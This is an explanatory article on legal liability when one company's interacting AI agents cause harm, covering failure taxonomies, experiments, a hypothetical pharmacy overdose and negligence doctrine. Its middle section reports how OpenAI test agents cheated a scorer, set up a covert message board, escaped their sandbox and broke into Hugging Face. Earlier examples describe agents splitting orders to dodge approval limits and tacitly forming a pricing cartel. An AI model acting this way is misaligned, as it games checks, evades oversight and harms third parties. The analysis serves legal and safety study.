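# Liability for harm caused by the interaction of one company's AI agents

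## What is an interaction failure, and who could be liable for it?

An interaction failure arises from the way AI agents affect one another, and none of the agents would have produced it alone. When such a failure hurts someone, liability law determines who has to pay and, in serious cases, whom the state may punish. Courts usually start by looking for a careless person, a defective product, or a wrong by someone for whom the defendant is legally responsible. An interaction failure may not obviously involve any of these, because agents can cause harm together even when each one works as its maker promised.

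The question has become practical because companies have begun to connect agents that once worked separately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of setting up a new employee, where the personnel department's agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. The paper, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, covers only systems in which one organisation controls every agent.

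### Agents, deployers and vendors

An agent, in this context, is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. Lawyers use the same word for a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Unlike that person, software has no legal personality and cannot itself owe anyone money.

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or an ordering system, observes the result, and plans again.

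A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through their outputs, messages or shared resources. Two agents that spend from the same budget form a system even if they never exchange messages, because each can leave the other short.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the agents and controls how they fit together. A vendor supplies a model, an agent, a tool or the software that connects them. One agent can involve several vendors. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which firms that sell agents largely obtain their models from other firms.

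A system with a single deployer falls under what the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues calls singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system on its own authority. The term does not cover cases where several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or where agents meet strangers' agents on the open internet.

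### Four kinds of interaction failure

The simplest kind of interaction failure is an error that passes from one agent to the next. In a hypothetical case from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Most of the loss comes from these three agents acting on the number without checking it.

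A chain can also fail without that kind of mistake. In another of the report's examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

Agents can also work against each other. Suppose a retailer has a stock agent that keeps products available and a cash agent that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent raises its orders, the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for purchases above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents may hit their targets while the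 retailer loses its bulk discounts and runs out of goods at random.

A third kind comes from a shared blind spot. If five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one model, a scheme that the model misses will get past all five. Their agreement then makes the fraud look safer than a single approval would, because they appear to be independent checks. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents lead one another into an error as they work.

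Finally, agents may coordinate in a way nobody intended. Two pricing agents in one retail group could each learn to follow the other's price rises, which would have the effect of a cartel even though nobody told them to form one. Reid and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents may acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

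The Gradient Institute's 2025 report uses a more detailed list of six failure modes. Besides monoculture collapse and conformity bias, it includes cascading reliability failures and communication failures, which cover the chain cases. The other two cause most conflicts between agents: deficient theory of mind, where an agent fails to allow for what other agents know or will do, and mixed motive dynamics, where agents with different targets undermine the common goal. The report's main conclusion is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

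### What experiments have measured

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the classification to which later studies keep returning, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy or MAST. Six expert annotators took part in the work, which covered seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and arrived at 14 failure modes. The current dataset holds 1,642 traces, the stored records of what agents received, wrote and did, and a language model labelled them. About 44% of the failures concern system design, such as the roles and tasks that builders gave to each agent. About 32% are misalignment between agents, and about 24% are failures to check the result. (The split of 42, 37 and 21% that many authors quote comes from an older version.)

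These percentages show the mix of failures, so they don't measure how often a working system fails. They fit the single-deployer case because MAST is based on agents that share a coordinating program and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes.

Other researchers have deliberately caused failures to watch them spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the count rose step by step, much as in the factory example.

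In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including web shopping, office work and software repair, and interfered with the agents' messages. They blocked some messages, delayed some, and altered or removed content in others. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

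In one of those silent runs, a worker agent sent the checking agent a message that was in valid form but lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the checking agent accepted it. The run counted as a failure even though its final answer was right, so the test of success was strict. Because the researchers created the faults, their figures measure the effects of bad messages but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

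The same study's comparison of layouts may matter more for liability than its failure rates, because in a company's own system the deployer chooses the layout. Teams with a second route for the same evidence still succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% for teams with a single route. Changing the layout rescued far more runs than replacing the model.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team layouts in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the work first. These figures need careful reading because both are estimates, drawn from the text of the traces, of how much extra work coordination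 failures cause. The share of tasks left unsolved was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. Single agents solved 46.6% of the tasks, and the separate agents solved 37.0%.

Teams sometimes did better than the single agent. On a financial analysis benchmark, teams with a coordinator beat it by 80.8%, while on a planning benchmark separate agents did 70.0% worse. A court could hardly call a company careless just for using several agents. It would do better to ask whether the layout suited the task and whether the system included a check.

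*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed discussions between agents with a sample of 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. Coordination errors appeared in 53% of the failures and 14% of the successes, and agents kept to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Teams whose agents all used the same model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, which the researchers took as a sign of shared blind spots.

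Better models may not fix this. According to the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), large models reach near-total consensus and hardly correct one another, while small models stay more independent. Kim and colleagues, however, found that more capable models did better in every layout. Both can be true, because a team may be right more often and still be harder to correct when it is wrong. Where the models used in the experiments were disclosed, they are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates have probably changed. None of these experiments looked for the fourth kind of failure, coordination that the deployer never intended.

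### A pharmacy with three agents

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy group fills repeat prescriptions with three AI agents. Each comes from a different vendor, and the group connected them itself. A stock agent picks the product, a dosing agent writes the instructions for the patient, and a dispatch agent sends the parcel.

One day the usual tablet runs out. The stock agent substitutes a double-strength tablet of the same medicine, as its specification allows, and records the change in a separate field. The dosing agent's vendor did not build it to read that field, so it works from the original order and writes "take two tablets", which would have been correct for the usual product. The dispatch agent confirms that the parcel contains the product and label the other two agents supplied, and sends it. The patient takes twice the prescribed dose and ends up in hospital.

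Each agent met its specification, and the pharmacy's own system held the one fact needed to prevent the harm. The harm would not have occurred if the dosing agent had read the field or if the stock agent had never changed the strength. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) states that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

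### The legal vocabulary

Six terms describe most of the ways the patient could recover money or the defendants could divide the cost among themselves. US and European law broadly share these terms but differ in the details. The specific rules below are from US law as Gabison and Xian summarise it.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would have to say what the pharmacy group or a vendor should have done, such as running a trial order with a substituted product. Two forms of negligence fit a deployer especially well, and both rest on the deployer's own fault. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable inquiry into how it works, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it.

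Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed. The standard case is an employer who is liable for an employee's carelessness on the job, however careful the employer was. Employers are not normally liable in this way for independent contractors, and courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and the degree of control. Gabison and Xian assume for their analysis that the deployer of an AI agent has enough control. It is harder to say whether software can commit a wrong, which vicarious liability requires.

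Strict liability does not require a failure of care. Where it applies, the pharmacy group would have to pay even if it proved that it had tested its system thoroughly.

Under product liability, the makers and sellers of a defective product are liable for the harm it causes. The defect may be in the manufacture, the design, or the warnings and instructions, and the victim may sue any firm in the supply chain. The liability is usually strict, but for design defects courts may ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. Software also has features of both a product and a service, and harm from a service is usually judged under negligence. In the pharmacy case, the patient also has to decide whether the defective product was one of the agents or the combination.

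Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. Suppose a court holds the pharmacy group and two vendors liable for a $900,000 loss. The patient may collect the full sum from the pharmacy group, even if one of the vendors is bankrupt. The rule applies only after the patient has established that each party is liable.

After paying the $900,000, the pharmacy group may demand that the two vendors pay their shares of it. This claim between defendants is called contribution, and the patient has no part in it.

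### What a single deployer changes

The patient in the pharmacy case knows whom to sue because one organisation chose the three agents, connected them, decided which fields each would receive, and took the customer's order. If the agents had belonged to three independent companies, each could have blamed the others, and no one company would have had authority over the whole system. The single deployer is also the most likely to hold the traces, although Pitre and colleagues note that it can be hard to identify the agent or step responsible even after a system has clearly failed.

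The patient knows whom to sue and can prove harm from the overdose, but to recover, the patient must still show that the pharmacy group took too little care, that a product it is legally responsible for was defective, or that it is liable for someone else's wrong. The group can respond that it bought three working agents and that all three did what their vendors promised.

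## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and what do the lawsuits claim?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and outside investigators have described the incident in detail. Unlike the pharmacy group in the earlier example, OpenAI had trained the models itself. It also ran the test and the environment in which the agents worked. By mid-November, a nonprofit and the state of California had each sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. Neither plaintiff is seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

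### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report that it runs such tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep agents off the internet and out of its other systems. It switches off some safeguards so that the result reflects everything the model can do. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

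The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and mostly these agents began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents' activity in an internal service that every agent used to fetch software, and started leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

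The agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they reached those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An early agent passed the mistaken belief to one that joined later, which then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. The error spread from agent to agent, as the manufacturer's misread "10.5K" did, and helped produce a coordinated attack.

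According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and what the company calls limited internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several clusters. During the attack, they also entered accounts belonging to users of other companies' services.

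### Could one agent have done it alone?

METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the agents built solvable versions of many of the impossible tasks and collected information about the scorer from agents whose runs had ended.

Part of the explanation is that the agents divided the work. The newcomer that handed out assignments sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The other part is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest, whereas a lone agent could gain nothing from an experiment that ended its run.

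METR qualifies this conclusion, noting that further experiments are needed to be sure how hard the milestones were and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer.

OpenAI's report, however, attributes the main chain of the break-in to one agent running the research model. A defendant could argue that this single capable agent did the harm and that the hundreds of others made little difference. Yet the agents repeatedly built on one another's work. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest, and agents in separate runs reproduced the first successful intrusion after it appeared on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. The scale of the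 attack clearly came from interaction, but it is harder to say whether the first entry required it.

The incident mostly fits the fourth kind of interaction failure, coordination that nobody intended. OpenAI did not intend these agents to work together, but it had trained the research model to collaborate, so it should not have been surprised that they could.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report traces the problem to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and began to add their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from these messages. Around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

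A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued until the volume of agent activity caused the service to fail late on 4 July.

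On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over the service at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline that day, and over the next day or so it blocked the weak points it had found and told the software's vendor about the flaw. The leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the next day the agents had a new message board, having found another way to leave messages in the same service. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was in use. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July.

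Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI staff investigated an alert about activity inside the company's research systems and then stopped the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

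OpenAI's response in early July addressed the software flaw and the shared login, which were faults in individual parts of the system, but not the cooperation between agents. OpenAI then restarted the tests with agents that had learned in an environment where cooperation was possible. Staff who handled the June alert had identified the message board, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about it, which raises a separate question about what the company as a whole knew. In OpenAI's defence, the agents that reached Hugging Face used a different, previously unknown flaw. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

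### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued on 29 September 2026. The complaint names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-access statute, which forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission.

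Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers can bring a civil claim under that statute, so LASST cannot use it directly. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, including switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks that they could not solve as intended.

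A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property itself. LASST says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna. The organisation must have spent the time responding to a threat to its existing mission, and not on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that LASST diverted no staff time, because giving briefings on dangerous technology is its normal work. If a judge agreed, the suit could fail without any ruling on responsibility for the agents.

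LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. Since January 2026, this section has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. The computer-access claim requires knowledge, and LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff, whereas the agents' direct victim was Hugging Face.

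The suit seeks an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. An order limited to knowing access might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI, by its own account, did not link its agents to the intrusion until a week after it had ended.

Hugging Face could bring a stronger claim, because it owns or leases the computers and suffered the intrusion. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the "obvious potential plaintiff" but that "structural reasons" kept it from taking action. LASST has an interest in this explanation, because it has to justify suing over an attack on somebody else.

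### California's complaint

The California Attorney General sued the same two OpenAI organisations on 16 November 2026, along with up to 100 further defendants whom the state has not yet identified. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

The state mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of how OpenAI chose to run its tests. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their protections, and put them into a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control.

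All of these allegations concern decisions and statements by the company, so the state does not need to prove which of the 700 agents got into Hugging Face first, or whether any one of them could have done it alone. It also does not have to persuade a court that software can commit a wrong for which its owner is liable. It must still show that OpenAI's decisions created the danger, but it can treat the agents as a group when doing so.

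The Unfair Competition Law is more useful to the state than to LASST. The Attorney General can sue without having lost anything and can seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation. The total will depend on what a court counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. California courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

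The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that contact with Hugging Face then revealed the connection to the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the attack had ended.

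### What public nuisance requires

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Traditional examples of public nuisances include a blocked road and a factory whose fumes spread over a town.

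California courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. The defendant must have created or helped create the condition. The main remedy is abatement, in which the court orders the defendant to end the condition or pay for its removal.

This claim may suit harm with many contributors, as a case on lead paint shows. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had to pay to remove lead paint from homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use, knowing it was dangerous. The public authorities won without tracing the paint in each house to a particular company. California's case against OpenAI is simpler in this respect, because every agent involved belonged to OpenAI.

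The harder question is whether the harm was public. A break-in at one private company, such as Hugging Face, does not normally interfere with a right that everyone shares. The California Attorney General describes the danger as a threat to anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The complaint also cites other incidents, which according to Stanciuc include activity at the Wikimedia Foundation and the copying of data from Australian government websites. The state says that in some cases agents accessed employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

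OpenAI may also argue that nothing is left to abate, because it disabled ExploitGym in July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The state would have to show that the danger comes from how OpenAI tests its models in general, and the other incidents would be relevant to that too.

Courts disagree on how far public nuisance extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the doctrine does not cover making and selling lawful products. California courts have allowed broader claims, and the state's complaint against OpenAI is mainly about dangerous tests rather than sales. Harm from a test that escapes a company's premises looks more like harm from factory fumes than harm from a prescription drug.

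### OpenAI's response

OpenAI does not deny that its agents carried out the attack. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on the BBC and the Guardian, OpenAI said that most of the cases it had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact, and that it had been transparent with the Attorney General's office. The office accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

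The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their models. This supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but it may not help much in court. If every major lab knew that agents could behave this way, it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

OpenAI's stronger argument, made in its report, is that it has to measure what a model can do without safeguards in order to design the right ones before release. A court weighing the social value of the tests would have to take this seriously. However, the report also says that the system-level guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A filter that stops a model from hacking would spoil a test of its hacking ability, but it is less obvious why the test had to run without a monitor that could have alerted staff.

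OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the attack was a serious incident. As of 17 November, Bot Mutiny knew of no ruling in the state's case and no answer from OpenAI in court. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they are served with a complaint, so OpenAI may not file its answer to the state until mid-December 2026.

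## Can a victim prove negligence without showing which agent failed?

A victim can usually prove negligence without showing which agent failed if one company runs all the agents. Negligence depends on the conduct of people and companies, so the patient in the pharmacy case has to show that the pharmacy group was careless and that its carelessness led to the overdose, but not whether the stock, dosing or dispatch agent went wrong. The claim is more likely to fail because nobody can establish what a careful company would have done about how the agents worked together, or whether that would have helped.

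To prove negligence in an American court, the patient must show that they were injured, that the group owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, and that the injury falls within the scope of liability, which most judges still call proximate cause.

### Duty

Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that a deployer's duty of care depends on its relationship with the victim. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm also has a general duty to take reasonable care. The pharmacy group owes its patient a duty on both grounds, as it did when human staff filled the prescriptions. Herbosch adds that using an AI agent does not raise the standard of care.

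Duty becomes an obstacle when the victim has lost only money. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Even if the agent's developer was careless, the consumer has no negligence claim under existing doctrine, because the law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. A company in Hugging Face's position could face a similar problem if it spent heavily investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing.

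Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care to prevent their agents from doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk this employee posed. That reasoning applies at least as well to deployers as to developers, since deployers supervise the agents at work.

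### Breach

Herbosch expects a deployer to choose an agent that suits the job and to supervise it in use. He discusses agents one at a time, but both tasks also apply to a group. Three agents that each suit their job may still work badly together, and an employee who watches each agent separately may never notice that one fails to act on a message from another.

The patient could point to several omissions by the pharmacy group. It connected the dosing agent to the stock agent without finding out which fields the dosing agent read. It never ran a trial order with a substituted product. Once the system was live, nothing alerted staff when the tablet's strength differed from that on the original order. These are failures in combining, testing and monitoring the agents, and the patient can prove them from contracts, test plans and emails.

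The patient can prove negligence even if nobody can explain how the models arrived at their outputs. Ramakrishnan notes that in negligent supervision cases, courts look at things like accident rates and the quality of employee training. They don't need to understand the neuroscience of the employee who made the mistake, and he thinks they don't need to open the "black box" of an AI model either.

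The group might reply that a pharmacist approved every order. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, doubts that such approval achieves much. He describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot that had already malfunctioned led people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. He concludes that a deployer is careless if it relies on human oversight without designing the work so that people can exercise it in practice.

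Because people cannot stay alert through long routine tasks, Herbosch sees a case for slightly relaxing the standard of care for those who oversee AI systems in such work, which would favour deployers. A relaxed standard may be fair to the pharmacist on duty, but it gives little help to the pharmacy group, because a simple program can compare two tablet strengths on every order without getting tired.

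A deployer could also argue that no precaution was available, because nobody can predict how agents will behave together. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, similarly argues that if current science cannot prevent a failure in an advanced model, a court cannot name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead at all can be careless. He cites an English case from 1951 in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Likewise, a pharmacy that cannot make three agents safe together can leave them unconnected.

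### The Learned Hand formula

Courts and scholars often explain breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with no attendant on board. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the pharmacy group could have added a check that compares the product, the label and the original prescription before each parcel leaves. The check would cost $40,000 a year and remove a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a $3 million harm. The expected loss without it is $3 million divided by 50, or $60,000 a year. That is more than the check would cost, so the group was negligent not to add it.

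The answer depends heavily on the 1-in-50 estimate. The cost of the check equals the expected loss at a chance of 1 in 75. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is only $30,000, which is less than the check costs, so under the formula the group was not negligent in skipping it. The result also changes if the check catches only half of the dangerous orders, because it then prevents $30,000 of expected loss at the original 1-in-50 risk, which is again less than it costs.

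There may be no sound estimate of this chance. The vendors' error rates do not provide one, because all three agents in the pharmacy case did what their vendors promised. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues do not provide one either, because they used planted faults. Htin sees the same difficulty with AI in general and proposes that deployers report failures and near misses to a central database, so that courts and companies could estimate the probability of harm. He also warns that, in hindsight, a jury may find it obvious that somebody should have taken the missing precaution.

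But in the pharmacy case, the group could have learned a good deal from its own records. The dosing agent never read the field that recorded substitutions, so every change of strength was likely to produce a wrong label. If the stock agent made 200 such changes a year, one would eventually cause serious harm. One trial order would have exposed the problem at almost no cost. The difficulty was thinking of that trial, which gets harder as a system grows. With three agents, there are three pairs in which a mismatch like this could occur, and with 20 agents there are 190.

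The patient can still prove negligence even if no expert can reliably estimate the risk, because jurors do not have to do the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They may consider a group careless if it never asked whether its agents understood one another.

### Factual cause

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's careless conduct. The patient therefore has to apply it to the pharmacy group's omissions, not to the individual agents, by asking whether a trial order or a cross-check would have prevented the overdose.

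Here the answer is easy, because the fault was simple and testing would have revealed it at once. It is much harder in a case like the power-grid example, where one agent took "stable" to mean "repaired", because testers might have run hundreds of exchanges without seeing that misunderstanding. Weil argues that claims against AI developers will often fail because a victim cannot show what more testing would have revealed about an opaque model.

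Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeal. A naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, the court may find that the negligence caused it.

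In *Zuchowicz*, the government admitted that its doctors "and/or" its pharmacists had been negligent, and the case went on without anyone determining which group was at fault. The victim did not need to know, because the government was responsible for both.

Proof can work similarly when one company deploys all the agents. Suppose the pharmacy group has lost its traces. Experts put the chance that the stock agent made the decisive error at 40%, the dosing agent at 35% and the dispatch agent at 15%. The remaining 10% is the chance that the patient misread a correct label. If three independent companies ran the agents, the patient could lose against all three, because none would be more likely than not to have caused the harm. Since the pharmacy group ran all three, there is a 90% chance that one of its agents made the decisive error.

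A patient suing a single deployer can argue that a final cross-check would have caught an error by any of the agents. If the check would have been reliable, there is a 90% chance that its absence caused the overdose. But if the patient complains only that the group tested the dosing agent badly, the chance of causation falls back to 35%, and the claim fails.

Courts have some ways to help a victim who faces several defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. Both hunters had been careless, but a vendor whose agent met its specification may not have been. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) suggests market share liability for cases in which nobody knows whose AI caused the harm. Under this doctrine, which the same court created for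 a drug sold by many makers, each company pays in proportion to its market share. A patient does not need this doctrine if they know that one pharmacy group ran the whole system.

### When no single cause was necessary

The but-for test can give an absurd result when there were more causes than necessary. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Each fire-setter can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway, so under the test neither of them caused the damage.

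The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, addresses this with a rule on multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The official commentary extends the rule to acts that were not enough alone. In its example, three people independently lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain road. Each person's act counts as a cause even though none was necessary, because the force of any two would have been enough.

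The same pattern could arise at a bank where five fraud-detection agents vote on each payment and three approvals are enough for it to go through. Suppose all five approve a fraudulent payment. If any one of them had voted against it, the payment would still have passed four to one, so no single agent's mistake was a but-for cause of the loss.

The victim can treat the bank's voting system as one piece of conduct and ask what would have happened if the bank had designed it with care. For example, if the bank was careless to use five variants of one model, the victim has to show that a more varied group would probably have stopped the payment, which is an ordinary but-for question. The victim would need the Restatement's rule on multiple sufficient causes if five separate companies had each carelessly supplied one vote. The rule is also useful if the victim sues a vendor as well as the bank,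 and each defendant argues that the other's carelessness would have been enough to cause the harm.

### Damages for a lost chance

Sometimes the evidence will show only that better testing might have prevented the harm. Under the usual standard, a victim who proves a 40% chance that better testing would have prevented it receives nothing, because the company's carelessness was probably not the cause.

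*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests borrowing the loss-of-chance doctrine from medical law. When a doctor fails to give proper treatment, it may be impossible to know whether the treatment would have worked. Some courts then award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's failure caused it. If the patient in the pharmacy case suffered a $900,000 loss, and there was a 40% chance that proper testing would have prevented it, the award would be $360,000.

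As Herbosch acknowledges in the longer article, courts mainly use this doctrine in medical malpractice cases. A pharmacy's mistake is close to that field, but the victim of a failed logistics system would be asking the court to extend the law. The doctrine could also reduce some victims' damages. If a court applied its formula to every case, a victim who proved a 60% chance would receive $540,000 instead of the full $900,000. The doctrine also requires an estimate of how likely a test was to reveal an interaction failure, which may be as hard to find as the probability in the Hand formula.

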